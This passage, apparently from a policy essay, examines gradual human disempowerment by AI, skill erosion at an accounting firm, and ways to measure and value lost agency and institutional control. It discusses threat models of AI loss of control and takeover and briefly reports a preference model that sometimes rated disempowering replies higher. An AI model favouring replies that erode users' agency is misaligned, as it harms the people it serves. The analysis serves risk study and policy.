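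Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the absolute form, people struggle to afford necessities or to understand the laws they live under. In the relative form, they may be richer than today but have less say in decisions. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools and wider audiences for their art than ever before but are marginal within modern states. The relative form is harder to detect because income and output can rise while it happens. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adds that a gradual loss of control has no single agent behind it and no single defining event.

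### Would people let it happen?

One objection to gradual scenarios is that people would notice and resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that these scenarios treat technology as the main cause of social change and leave out organised opposition. Jedlička sees plenty of feedback in them that makes matters worse, but none that slows the change. People also act on what they expect. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and fear of AI could likewise cause a major social conflict before AI itself has displaced many people.

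Jedlička is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss regulation, redistribution and cultural norms against excessive reliance on AI. They reply that companies have a financial reason to evade the rules, and that a country that gives up the economic benefits of AI may lose power to countries that don't. This explains why isolated resistance could fail, but it is less convincing against coordinated resistance, and they themselves believe that people can still change course. Their evidence that corrections backfire consists of examples, which cannot show that corrections usually do. Norway, for instance, was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, although it still relies on its citizens' work and taxes in a way that a highly automated state would not.

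Another objection is that new technology has usually made people better off and created new jobs. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to move into more complex work. They argue that AI may compete with people in nearly all cognitive work, including any new jobs that appear. Their reply holds only if AI becomes good and cheap enough to do those new jobs.

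No society has yet gone through the whole process, so the thesis is a reasoned warning. It is a good reason to monitor how far institutions still depend on people. Jedlička's objection is an equally good reason to also record resistance and recovery, since a decline over five years may not continue for fifty.

### The accounting firm that gave up its software

The closest observed example is much smaller. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) is a study of a firm that kept other companies' accounts. Its work included recording depreciation, the loss in value of assets such as buildings, machinery and cars. An earlier paper on the same firm, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), explains why this is difficult in Finland. A company may record one amount of depreciation in its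 own accounts and another for tax, and somebody has to track the difference year after year.

The firm bought specialised software that calculated both amounts and filled in the tax forms. The 2023 paper says the firm used it from 2008 to 2015, while the 2018 paper says it was used for over a decade. The software worked almost perfectly. An accountant with 15 years at the firm recalled that "everything came out ready-prepared". The software could also explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked. They stopped checking the reports, although they were legally responsible for them. One sometimes paid no attention during training, expecting the software to handle any change in the law. The firm made one accountant responsible for keeping everyone's knowledge up to date, and encouraged but did not require the others to attend outside courses.

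In 2015 managers replaced the software with a general accounting system to standardise the firm's technology. The new system had no special functions for these assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The accountant responsible for everyone's knowledge disliked the decision and soon left. While the firm was planning the change, the other accountants couldn't say which features they would need, because they didn't know everything the old software did. One of those features was the allocation of depreciation differences, which somebody had dismissed as a "luxury feature".

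The firm found out what it had lost because its figures were wrong. Some months after the change, clients and the tax agency began asking why balance sheets did not match. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report in the earlier paper that nobody had allocated the differences for two years. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. The researchers found the problem by accident while interviewing staff about automation in general, when three experienced accountants said they were struggling.

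Recovery took outside help and a lot of work. Consultants from the company that had sold the old software traced the missing differences and produced correct tax reports. The accountants studied tax law and opened old client records to work out how the software had reached its results. Managers made training compulsory and told staff to write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, skills were clearly improving. One accountant was unhappy that she now spent most of her time on fixed assets, when she had previously done mostly ordinary bookkeeping.

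The firm still had some of the skill, since the unit's director was highly proficient at the task. She was surprised to learn that her accountants weren't. Managers also had full authority over the software and exercised it. But the firm had too few people who could do the work by hand, and nobody in charge of the change knew they would be needed.

The evidence has limits. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues conducted 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the loss of skill themselves, and relied on participants' memories instead of testing their skills. One of the accountants had never done the task by hand before the software arrived, so she had never acquired the skill and could not have lost it. Recovery was also probably easier than it would be with modern AI, because depreciation follows published rules that the accountants could rebuild in a spreadsheet. An office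 trying to reconstruct a neural network's reasoning would have no such rules to consult.

### Loss of control in public institutions

There is no equally detailed case of a public institution losing and regaining control. The best-known case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which involved false accusations of fraud. Chin and colleagues say that the Netherlands used AI to flag applicants as high-risk between 2013 and 2019 and that the system discriminated against some groups. They suggest that it in effect pursued a goal the state did not intend, by flagging people for features related to nationality and income. The bad decisions went on for years, which suggests that the state's means of noticing and correcting them were weak. But the case doesn't show that officials had forgotten how to assess a claim. An agency with excellent caseworkers could produce the same result if nobody with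 authority checked the flags against the facts.

An institution can also lose control without delegating anything to AI. Chin and colleagues observe that AI makes fake evidence easy to produce, while checking it still takes a court considerable effort. A court that had never bought AI software could therefore fall behind in checking evidence, and a measure that counted only what institutions delegate would miss this loss.

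### Ways to describe and score control

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They exclude outcomes that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise. They divide control into four aspects, which fit the accounting firm fairly well, though the matches in the last column are inferences.

| Aspect of control | What it requires | At the accounting firm |
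|---|---|---|
| Setting and resetting goals | Choosing goals and changing them when circumstances change | Managers chose a new goal, standard software, without knowing what it would disrupt |
| Control loop | Sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting on it | Accountants had stopped checking reports, and outsiders noticed the errors |
| Requisite variety | Enough capacity to cope with whatever goes wrong | Too few people could calculate depreciation by hand |
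| Goal alignment | Parts of the organisation working towards compatible goals | Saving time worked against keeping up skills |

Chin and colleagues apply these aspects to individuals, coordinated groups such as companies and governments, and humanity as a whole. They also stress that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. In the accounting firm, for example, managers controlled which software the firm used, but accountants had lost control of the figures. A register entry would therefore need to name both who lost control and what they lost control of.

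The third aspect matters most for measurement, because ordinary performance figures can hide a loss of capacity. The Swedish payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and resolved queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven minutes for people. According to Chin and colleagues, service then got much worse in unusual cases and the company went back to hiring people. An average over all conversations would still have looked good, because most were routine.

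The framework works better as a checklist than as a scale. Chin and colleagues let whoever sets a goal decide what counts as "plausible" or "reliable", so two agencies could not compare scores. Their definition also doesn't require people to control the AI itself, so the benefits agency with the flawless model would seem to be in control until the law changed. The requirement to be able to reset goals would reveal the problem earlier only if someone tested it before the law changed.

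For whole societies, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of national output, the share produced by AI, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. For culture, they suggest tracking the proportion of widely consumed content that people create, and for politics, the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether citizens can understand it. These figures would help detect trends, but none measures influence directly. Laws, for example, were growing more complicated long before AI, and AI could also help citizens read them. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need a way to distinguish AI that strengthens people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

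Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express the problem as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is what AI systems can do at time t that has serious consequences, and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt those systems. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the formula is less precise than it looks. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge this and treat the gap as shorthand. They add that a widening gap may still leave an adequate safety margin, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe.

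Their distinction between delegation and permanent disempowerment is more useful for a register. People who have delegated a great deal may still have effective decision rights, alternatives to the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Disempowerment is permanent only when humanity has lost both its influence over the long-term future and any realistic way to regain it, which could happen even while people remain prosperous. A single agency score from 0 to 1 would hide this difference. Two countries could both score 0.2 today, even if one could restore human decision-making within a year and the other never could. A register should therefore record current influence and the prospects of recovery separately.

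### Four indicators, and how each could mislead

An organisation could start by observing four things: how long it takes to resume correct work without the system, what share of decisions a named person can explain and overturn, how many staff can do so, and what it would cost to change provider. This proposal draws largely on the accounting case and needs testing. Each indicator can overstate or understate the loss of control.

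| Indicator | Falsely reassuring if | Falsely alarming if |
|---|---|---|
| Time to resume correct work | Staff know when the test is coming, or get only easy cases | A reliable backup means that nobody will need to work by hand |
| Share of decisions a named person can explain and overturn | The person only repeats the software's explanation | Most of the decisions are too trivial to need explaining |
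| Number of staff able to do so | They are all close to retirement, or far too few for the workload | The organisation could easily hire more |
| Cost of changing provider | The estimate leaves out what staff would have to relearn | Most of the cost is a single transfer of data |

The word "correct" is essential in the first indicator. The accounting firm kept producing accounts after it withdrew the software, so a manager timing the return to work might have recorded almost no interruption. Nobody noticed the errors for months, and skills took about two years to improve clearly. A fair test would involve switching off the system without warning for a sample of cases, including some difficult ones, and having an outside expert check the results. Repeating the test each year would help distinguish delegation from a lasting loss. An office that needs a week to recover this year and three months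 next year is becoming less able to reverse its choice to delegate, even if its daily work is as good as ever.

The second indicator comes closest to measuring institutional control as defined here, but is the easiest to fake. The tax agency sometimes asked the accounting firm about unclear items, and the software suggested answers. "I just copy-pasted the text," one accountant said. An auditor who read those replies would have concluded that the firm could explain its figures. The number of decisions that staff overturn is also unreliable, because a low number could mean that the software is accurate or that nobody is checking it. An auditor could avoid both problems by planting a few wrong decisions among the real ones and counting how many of them staff notice, explain and reverse.

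A legal right to contest a decision doesn't guarantee that a person can overturn it. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that procedures for contesting decisions depend on expertise and institutional standing, which may already have eroded by the time people need them. In Sahoo's simulation of a future government that relies on highly capable AI, such procedures and related safeguards delay an irreversible loss of human capacity from 15–20 years to 25–35 years but don't prevent it. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not a forecast, but the argument applies to any agency that gives claimants a right of appeal. If the official who hears the appeal can only rerun the same software, the agency should not count the decision as one that a person can overturn.

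For the third indicator, a headcount is of little use unless it is compared with the workload. Klarna said its assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents, so keeping ten experts would have preserved the knowledge but only a small fraction of the capacity. How the skill is distributed also matters. Before 2015, the accounting firm could have listed the director and the accountant responsible for everyone's knowledge as able to do the task, but the director had a unit to run and the accountant was about to leave. A better record would show how many people have recently done the work unaided and how many would remain if the most experienced one left.

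The cost of changing software supplier shows how much bargaining power the current supplier has. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that an organisation becomes more dependent on its supplier as its own skills decline. The accounting firm still had to pay the supplier for advice after it stopped using the software. Its managers had expected a standard system to be more efficient. An estimate that covered only licences and installation would have left out the consultants and two years of relearning.

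A low switching cost can also be misleading. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2025 three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. An agency might be able to move from one to another in an afternoon, which would protect it against a price rise. It would still be unable to decide a claim if all three were unavailable, or to explain a decision without them if a court ordered it to.

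## Choosing between money, weighted scores and separate measures

A hospital that has taken all these measurements may know how much money its AI software saves each year, how often its doctors find growths without it, and how many of them could keep the clinic running if it failed. To decide whether to pay for regular practice without the software, the hospital still has to compare a sum of money with a detection rate.

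Fankhauser and colleagues call this step valuation, their word for any comparison of the merits of actions or objects. Their study for the 2013 UN paper describes four families of methods. Economic valuation converts every effect into money. Multicriteria analysis scores each option on several criteria and adds up the weighted scores. Composite indices use similar arithmetic to compare places. Qualitative and semi-quantitative tables list the effects side by side and leave the comparison to the decision-maker.

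### Putting a price on a lost skill

Economic valuation multiplies the amount lost, in natural units, by a price per unit:

value of a loss = quantity lost × price per unit

Both figures are easy to find for a ruined rice crop. A non-economic loss has no market price, so economists estimate a shadow price, which is roughly what people would pay if they could trade the thing.

Revealed preference methods estimate this price from what people already spend on something related, such as travel to a park or treatment for an illness. Fankhauser and colleagues describe a study in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, that compared a village with polluted water to one without. The researchers added up the costs to crops, livestock and health, measuring the health costs by sick days and medical treatment, and arrived at $53 per household per year.

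An economist could value a doctor's lost skill similarly, by adding up what it costs to treat the cancers the doctor misses when the software is off, or what hospitals spend on refresher courses. Wages would be a poorer guide because they may stay the same while the skill fades.

Stated preference methods instead use surveys that ask how much people would be willing to pay to keep something, or how much they would be willing to accept for losing it. Surveys can detect values that don't show up in anyone's spending, such as the comfort of knowing that some doctors can still work unaided. But the answers may be unreliable because respondents have no money at stake. Fankhauser and colleagues share this concern, but note that thousands of studies have examined the biases involved. A United States government agency also endorsed such surveys in 1993 for valuing the environmental damage from the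 Exxon Valdez oil spill.

The two survey questions can produce very different answers. A patient with little money might offer $20 a year to help the local doctors keep the skill but want $2,000 to accept its loss, because only the offer is limited by what the patient can afford. The choice of question also involves an assumption about rights, since asking what patients would pay implies that they have to buy the skill, while asking what they would accept implies that it is already theirs. Serdeczny makes a related criticism, that economic valuation can hide disputes about power and ownership by assuming they are already settled.

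New surveys are expensive, so analysts often take a price from an earlier study and adjust it, which economists call benefit transfer. Quah and Chia used this method to estimate the health costs of a change in particulate pollution in Singapore at about $3.75 billion, or 2 per cent of gross national product in 2009. They had to assume that Singaporeans had similar preferences to people in the developed countries where the original research was done. A borrowed price is less reliable when the two settings are less alike, so a price for the skill of Polish endoscopists would be a poor guide to the value of what translators lose.

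### Why a figure may be better than none

The best argument for using money is that effects without a monetary value tend to be left out of decisions. Fankhauser and colleagues warn that even careful cost-benefit analyses may "continue to disregard some non-economic effects". If a hospital's business case lists $500,000 in savings and describes the loss of skill only in words, the total is still $500,000, as if the skill were worth nothing.

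Climate economists have tried to correct for such omissions. Serdeczny reports that William Nordhaus added 25 per cent to his estimate of climate damage to reflect effects he had not priced. This crude adjustment is probably more accurate than adding nothing, but it can't serve as an estimate of non-economic loss because Nordhaus's list of omissions included extreme events and possible catastrophes.

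Valuing losses in money also makes them easier to compare with unrelated spending. A hospital could spend the same sum on a new scanner, two more nurses or practice without AI. Even if it refuses to put a price on that practice, a hospital that won't spend $100,000 a year on it has acted as if it were worth less than that.

Sometimes the analyst needs only a rough idea of the price. Fankhauser and colleagues recommend asking how large an unpriced loss would have to be to reverse a decision, an amount they call the switching value. Suppose full automation would save the hospital $500,000 a year, and automation with protected practice would save $400,000. Retained skill would then have to be worth at least $100,000 a year to justify the practice. If a serious software failure would cost the hospital $1 million more without practised doctors, a 10 per cent annual chance of such a failure would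 justify the practice on its own. If the chance were lower, the practice would also need other benefits, such as catching the software's mistakes, to be worthwhile.

These numbers are invented, but the method suits a loss like this one because the hospital only has to decide whether the skill is worth more than a particular sum, not exactly how much it is worth.

### Values that resist a price

Serdeczny considers most non-economic values incommensurable, meaning that no common unit can measure them. In an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang, if one unit could measure the value of both a child and a beach holiday, a parent's attitudes to losing them should differ only in degree. Incommensurable things can still be ranked by importance, so people can choose between them without a common unit.

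Putting a price on some things may destroy their value. Serdeczny gives the example of friendship, which is valuable partly because nobody can buy it. An official's power to reverse a decision seems similar, since an official who named a price for giving it up would be corrupt. The same is true, less starkly, of a person's own judgement about how to vote.

The objection is weaker for skill, since a salary doesn't insult a bookkeeper. Putting a price on skill doesn't destroy it, though the price leaves out some of its value.

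Non-economic values also depend on context. When Marshall Islanders sought compensation for the effects of American nuclear tests, the anthropologist Laurence Carucci told the tribunal that Americans move home an average of six times in their lives and treat land as a commodity. To the Marshallese, he said, a parcel of land was part of a person's sense of self. The price of an acre elsewhere would therefore not measure their loss. The value of a working skill also varies from person to person. Mental arithmetic may be a convenience to an engineer and a source of local respect to a market trader, so a single price for losing it would be wrong for at least one of them.

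Care ethics, which has roots in feminist philosophy, supports a broader criticism of the UN paper's approach. If a loss is only an unmet preference, almost anything can make up for it, provided the person wants the replacement enough. But the UN does not treat human rights as replaceable in this way, so a government can't excuse a violation of the right to life by pointing to rising incomes. Some things may also matter morally even if no one says so in a survey.

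Care ethics starts instead from particular relationships and the responsibilities they create. At the hospital, this would mean asking who relies on the doctors' skill and who expects to learn it from them. A trainee who needs a senior colleague to teach her to read scans would count, even if no one had asked her in a survey what the teaching was worth to her.

This criticism of Fankhauser and colleagues is only partly fair. They describe frameworks based on well-being and rights as well as welfare, and they accept that rights can rule out some trade-offs. But the economic methods they describe measure preferences. Care ethics is more useful for deciding how to introduce software than for calculating compensation afterwards, because it can identify the people a hospital should protect but doesn't produce a sum of money.

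### When delegation changes what people want

Surveys face a further problem with AI, because a person who delegates a task may come to care less about being able to do it. By contrast, an islander can lose her land to rising seas without wanting it any less.

Suppose a survey asks doctors, just before their hospital buys AI software, what yearly payment would make up for losing their unaided skill. The average answer is $5,000, but three years later it is $500. An economist who used the later figure would conclude that the loss was a tenth as large. That could be right if the doctors have discovered that the skill was never very important, but they may instead have forgotten what it enabled them to notice.

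Some evidence suggests that people's approval is a poor guide to whether AI is good for their agency. Sharma and colleagues studied users' ratings and also tested a preference model, a program that developers use to train assistants by predicting which replies people will prefer. Its developers had explicitly trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes gave the higher score to a reply with more potential to disempower the user.

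Sharma and colleagues suggest that training on preferences may favour what people want in the short term over their long-term interests. They also acknowledge that people may have a robust desire to defer. If so, counting all deference as a loss would go against the wishes of the people the account is meant to protect. Neither the ratings nor the test shows that using AI changed anyone's preferences. To find out, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they began to delegate.

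Even then, it would be unclear whose answers to use. People who have never used the software don't know what it would free them to do, while people who have used it for years may not remember what they could do without it. The best respondents might be those who have used it and then gone back to working without it. The Finnish accountants who had to relearn depreciation would presumably have put a low price on that knowledge in 2014 and a much higher one in 2016.

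A survey could also ask about values as well as preferences. Sharma and colleagues distinguish shallow preferences, which apply only to a specific case, from values, which guide a person across many situations. Doctors might accept $500 for their own lost skill and still believe that a doctor ought to be able to read a scan unaided. An account that recorded only the $500 would leave out that belief.

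### Weighted scores, and who sets the weights

Multicriteria analysis doesn't need prices. The people making a decision choose the criteria, score each option on every criterion, and decide how much each criterion should count. When the weights add up to 1, the total is:

total score = (weight A × score A) + (weight B × score B) + …

Zambia used this method to plan its adaptation to climate change. Its planners gave economic, environmental and social aims equal importance, chose 14 indicators, and scored each project from 1 to 9 on how much it would contribute to them. They ranked 39 actions and selected ten as urgent, with better early-warning systems among the top three. Bangladesh used the method to choose 15 priorities from more than 40 projects. Its planners preferred it to cost-benefit analysis partly because they lacked figures for some places and areas.

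A hospital could use the same procedure to choose between full automation and automation with protected unaided practice. In this illustrative example, full automation scores 90 out of 100 on throughput, the amount of work the hospital gets through, and 30 on retained skill. Protected practice scores 70 on throughput and 60 on skill. If *w* is the weight on skill, the weight on throughput is 1 − *w*, and the totals are:

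full automation = 90(1 − *w*) + 30*w* = 90 − 60*w*

protected practice = 70(1 − *w*) + 60*w* = 70 − 10*w*

The totals are equal when 20 = 50*w*, so the ranking flips at a weight of 0.4.

| Weight on skill | Full automation | Protected practice | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 78 | 68 | Full automation |
| 0.3 | 72 | 67 | Full automation |
| 0.4 | 66 | 66 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 60 | 65 | Protected practice |
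| 0.6 | 54 | 64 | Protected practice |

The hospital, the software and the doctors are the same in every row. Managers judged on waiting times might choose a weight of 0.3, while a medical school might choose 0.5. Each group would get a precise-looking recommendation for the option it probably already favoured.

Cost-benefit analysis also uses weights, in the form of prices, but these reflect the preferences of everyone who buys in the market or answers the survey. In multicriteria analysis, the weights usually come from the policymakers and managers involved in the decision. Fankhauser and colleagues see this as a strength, because it makes them think through their goals, but also as a threat to legitimacy, because the result can depend heavily on the weights. Whoever sets the weights may in effect make the decision, so who takes part matters as much as how the scores are calculated.

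The hospital could help staff and patients discuss the decision by publishing the tipping point. Protected practice wins if skill gets more than two-fifths of the weight, so they could argue about whether skill deserves that much. They would have little to discuss if the hospital announced only that full automation won by 72 to 67.

The scores need the same scrutiny. Suppose the assessors choose a scale for skill on which the same two options score 10 and 70 instead of 30 and 60. Full automation now totals 90 − 80*w*, protected practice totals 70 at any weight, and the ranking flips at a weight of 0.25. The managers' weight of 0.3 would then favour protected practice, although nobody had changed their mind about how important skill is.

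A weighted sum also lets speed make up for the complete loss of a skill. With the original scores and a weight of 0.3 on skill, an option that scored 100 on throughput and 0 on skill would total 70 and beat protected practice at 67. Serdeczny discusses a possible remedy for cost-benefit analysis, an output filter that excludes any option that violates certain rights, whatever its total. A similar filter would work here. If the hospital required a skill score of at least 50, it would reject full automation regardless of the weights. For losses that threaten a decent life, a capability threshold could supply the minimum. But Serdeczny cautions that filters may be hard to apply when every option carries some risk of loss. Someone also has to decide where to set the minimum.

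### Comparing places with an index

Composite indices use scores and weights to compare places instead of options. The WorldRiskIndex, which a United Nations University institute developed with an alliance of aid organisations, ranks 173 countries by the risk that their people will become victims of natural disasters. It has four components: exposure to hazards, susceptibility to harm, capacity to cope in the short term, and capacity to adapt in the long term. For each component, the compilers convert several indicators to a scale from 0 to 1 and combine them using weights. They then combine the four components with a second set of weights and express the result as a percentage. The weights come partly from a survey of experts, mainly in development work, and partly from statistical analysis.

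In the 2012 index, eight of the 15 countries at highest risk were island states. A ranking like this can direct attention and money to places that need them. An index of human agency could combine measures of skill, autonomy and institutional control to show which countries or industries are most at risk of losing them.

But an index can hide a loss that everyone shares. Compilers often convert an indicator to a score by giving the lowest value 0 and the highest 1. Suppose hospitals' unaided detection rates range from 20 to 40 per cent, so a hospital at 30 per cent scores 0.5. If every hospital's rate then falls by six percentage points, that hospital detects growths in only 24 per cent of examinations but still scores 0.5, because the range is now 14 to 34 per cent. The index would show no change, although patients everywhere would be worse protected. Compilers could avoid this by fixing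 the scale to an early year's values.

Even with a fixed scale, gains in one component can offset losses in another. New appeal procedures might make up for a decline in unaided skill and keep a country's score level, even if the officials hearing the appeals were losing the skill they needed to judge them.

### One scale for deaths, dollars and democracy

Researchers have already rated loss of agency on the same scale as deaths and financial losses. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from the AI risk repository. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

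The experts rated severity only for risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The levels covered ten areas of harm, and the table gives the top three levels for three of those areas.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democratic norms |
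|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

Loss of human agency and autonomy was not among the five risks that experts rated most severe in a scenario with no additional efforts to reduce them. Those five included dangerous AI capabilities, power centralisation and false information, and their average scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5. Even in a second scenario, where governments and organisations took pragmatic, cost-effective measures against the risks, the experts put the probability of catastrophic harm from loss of agency by 2030 at between 5 and 10 per cent.

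That probability is high, but it is hard to know what kind of catastrophe the experts had in mind. MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says loss of agency could leave people "less able to shape a fulfilling life". None of the ten areas of harm measures that, and none covers lost skill. The areas for civil rights and democratic norms come closest, but they fit institutional control better than they fit a person's own judgement.

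The experts therefore had to translate lost agency into harms that the scale covered. One justified a rating by citing losses of more than $10,000 from uses of AI that erode agency, and another cited suicides linked to people's reliance on AI for emotional support. These are serious possible consequences of losing agency, but the loss itself has no obvious place on the scale. Someone who gradually stops making decisions but stays healthy and solvent might count as unharmed.

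Saeri and colleagues recognised a similar problem with the welfare of AI systems, which also had no place on the scale. They told experts to adapt the area for human and civil rights, found that the experts struggled, and left the results out of their main charts. Loss of agency fits the scale better than AI welfare does, but its rating warrants some of the same caution.

The researchers also doubt that the harms within each level are equivalent. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong with more than 100 million deaths rather than more than one million. They add that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss, and that some may find a security disaster easier to picture than gradual social change. During testing, they raised the minimum financial loss for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already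 caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. As a result, a loss of $50 billion falls between two levels.

Arithmetic supports their doubts. Taken literally, the top of the "substantial" level equates 99 deaths with $100 million, or about $1 million per death. The top of the "severe" level equates a million deaths with $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. At the bottom of the "catastrophic" level, the figure is $100,000. These values differ by as much as a factor of a hundred, though the researchers did not intend the scale as a price list.

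Averaging the ratings is also a problem because it treats the steps between levels as equal. A risk that is certain to do substantial harm scores 3, the same as a risk with an even chance of doing negligible or catastrophic harm, although most governments would respond to the two very differently.

Overreliance on AI, which is closely related to lost agency, ranked 20th for severity but eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that most concerned them. This may be because people outside a specialism worry more about the risks they hear about most. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that experts may have had concerns that the severity scale didn't fully capture.

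They defend the single scale as an unavoidable compromise when comparing 24 risks. That compromise is reasonable for a funder who needs a rough order of priorities, but the ranking is much weaker evidence that losing agency matters less than the risks above it.

### Keeping the measures apart

Qualitative and semi-quantitative tables do not produce a total. The United Kingdom's 2012 climate change risk assessment covered hundreds of risks up to the end of the century. Its assessors estimated some in pounds and others in natural units, such as the area of land affected or the number of people harmed. For the rest, they relied on expert judgement or a review of the evidence. They rated each risk low, medium or high, and separately rated their confidence in the estimate and the urgency of acting. They did not weight the ratings or combine them.

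A hospital's table could give the yearly saving in dollars, the unaided detection rate as a percentage, the number of doctors able to work without the software, and a few sentences from doctors on how their work has changed. Each entry could have its own confidence rating, since the saving might be fairly certain while the reason for a lower detection rate is uncertain.

Some losses don't need to be measured. Fankhauser and colleagues argue that when a state loses its sovereignty, its people's right to self-determination has been violated, and that it is enough to record this. The same reasoning could apply when a claimant has a legal right to an explanation and nobody at the benefits agency can give one. The agency should record how many people this affects, but it doesn't need a severity score to establish that something has gone wrong.

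The UNFCCC recommends this kind of record in its synopsis of the 2013 paper. It advises that a detailed account of non-economic loss should use "a number of different metrics, not just a single number", partly because the estimates are uncertain and depend on value judgements. Fankhauser and colleagues add that anyone who combines the figures decides for others how the losses compare, whereas readers given separate figures can decide for themselves.

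The drawback of separate measures is that decision-makers may compare them badly. Without a formal method, a director might spend $100,000 to protect a skill in one department and refuse $10,000 to protect a similar skill in another, and not notice the inconsistency. A busy director might also look only at the savings. Unpriced losses can therefore still count for nothing, although separate measures make it easier for someone else to see what the director ignored.

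A register of lost agency should probably keep the separate measures as its permanent record and use prices or weights only for particular decisions. A hospital that has recorded its detection rates and staff numbers can later calculate a switching value or try different weights. If it has kept only a total score of 66, it can't work out how much came from speed and how much from skill.

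## Adding losses up over time

A hypothetical profession has 1,000 members, all able to do its work unaided. Forty retire each year and forty newcomers replace them, but the newcomers learn with AI assistance and only 20 of them ever reach the old standard without it. The number of members who can work unaided therefore falls by 20 a year, to 800 after ten years and 500 after twenty-five.

No year in that period looks like an incident. The number of able people never falls by as much as 4 per cent in a year, the profession always has 1,000 members, and the software may be improving their work. Someone could see the decline in yearly counts only by comparing them with the right year, and would still not know how much of it AI had caused.

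### Choosing a baseline

The profession will report 25 small falls if it compares each count with the previous year's, but a loss of half its able people if it compares the latest count with the one from before AI.

People's sense of what is normal can drift in the same way, which ecologists call shifting baseline syndrome. *Evidence of the shifting baseline syndrome in ethnobotanical research* recounts how the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly noticed that each generation of his colleagues judged change against the fish stocks from the start of their careers. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 case studies and found that younger people tend to hold lower baselines for the climate, wildlife, natural resources and pollution. Someone who takes charge of the imaginary profession in year ten, when it has 800 able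 people, would have seen only 300 of the full loss of 500 by year 25.

Official bodies can make the same mistake with good data. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* describes how a British conservation agency set restoration goals in 2012 for the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea. The agency used data from the previous ten years, and so ignored two centuries of decline. A medical college would make much the same mistake if it based its standard for unaided work on results recorded after AI arrived.

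The last full year before a service adopted AI is a reasonable default baseline. Doctors' unaided performance that year already depended on high-definition cameras and other equipment, but an older baseline isn't always better. One from 1970 would count as losses many skills that nobody now needs. If the service later has a good reason to change the baseline, it should keep the old series too, so that the loss stays on record.

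Even a fixed year may be the wrong baseline if the skill was already declining. Fankhauser and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing against an estimated unchanged climate. The equivalent here is the number of people who would be able to work unaided if the profession had never adopted AI.

### How much of the decline to blame on AI

A lot besides software can change in a profession over 25 years. Suppose courses have also become shorter, and eight of the 20 newcomers who miss the standard each year would have missed it without AI. AI then accounts for the other 12, or 120 of the 200 able people the profession lacks after ten years.

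Nobody can observe those eight directly, but researchers could estimate them by comparing hospitals that adopted AI with hospitals that did not. Suppose every trainee once reached the unaided standard, and a few years later 80 per cent reach it at hospitals without AI and 50 per cent at hospitals with it. The 20-point fall at hospitals without AI reflects everything else that changed, so AI accounts for the other 30 points of the fall at hospitals with it. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have fared alike, which may not be true if hospitals bought the software because they were already short of teachers. The comparison becomes impossible once every hospital has the software.

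Causes can also reinforce one another. Perhaps shorter courses alone would cause eight newcomers a year to fail and AI alone would cause four, but together they cause 20, because trainees with less time rely more on the software. There is no correct way to divide the other eight between the two causes, so an accurate entry would give AI's share as a range from four to 12.

Researchers often adjust for changes in staffing, but this could hide part of AI's effect. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which novices learn by working beside an expert and eventually match that expert's skill. When machines take over routine tasks, the best experts need fewer novices, and some novices end up with less skilled mentors. Output rises at once, but the best methods spread more slowly, even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same.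 An analyst who attributed the trainees' poorer results to their mentors would miss that automation had changed who mentored them.

In Ide's model, automation can also speed up growth if it lets the best experts supervise more people, because more novices then learn from them. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, since junior workers have fared relatively badly in exposed occupations. But the available data don't yet follow those workers to their next jobs. A profession could collect such data by recording who trains whom.

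### Stocks and yearly flows

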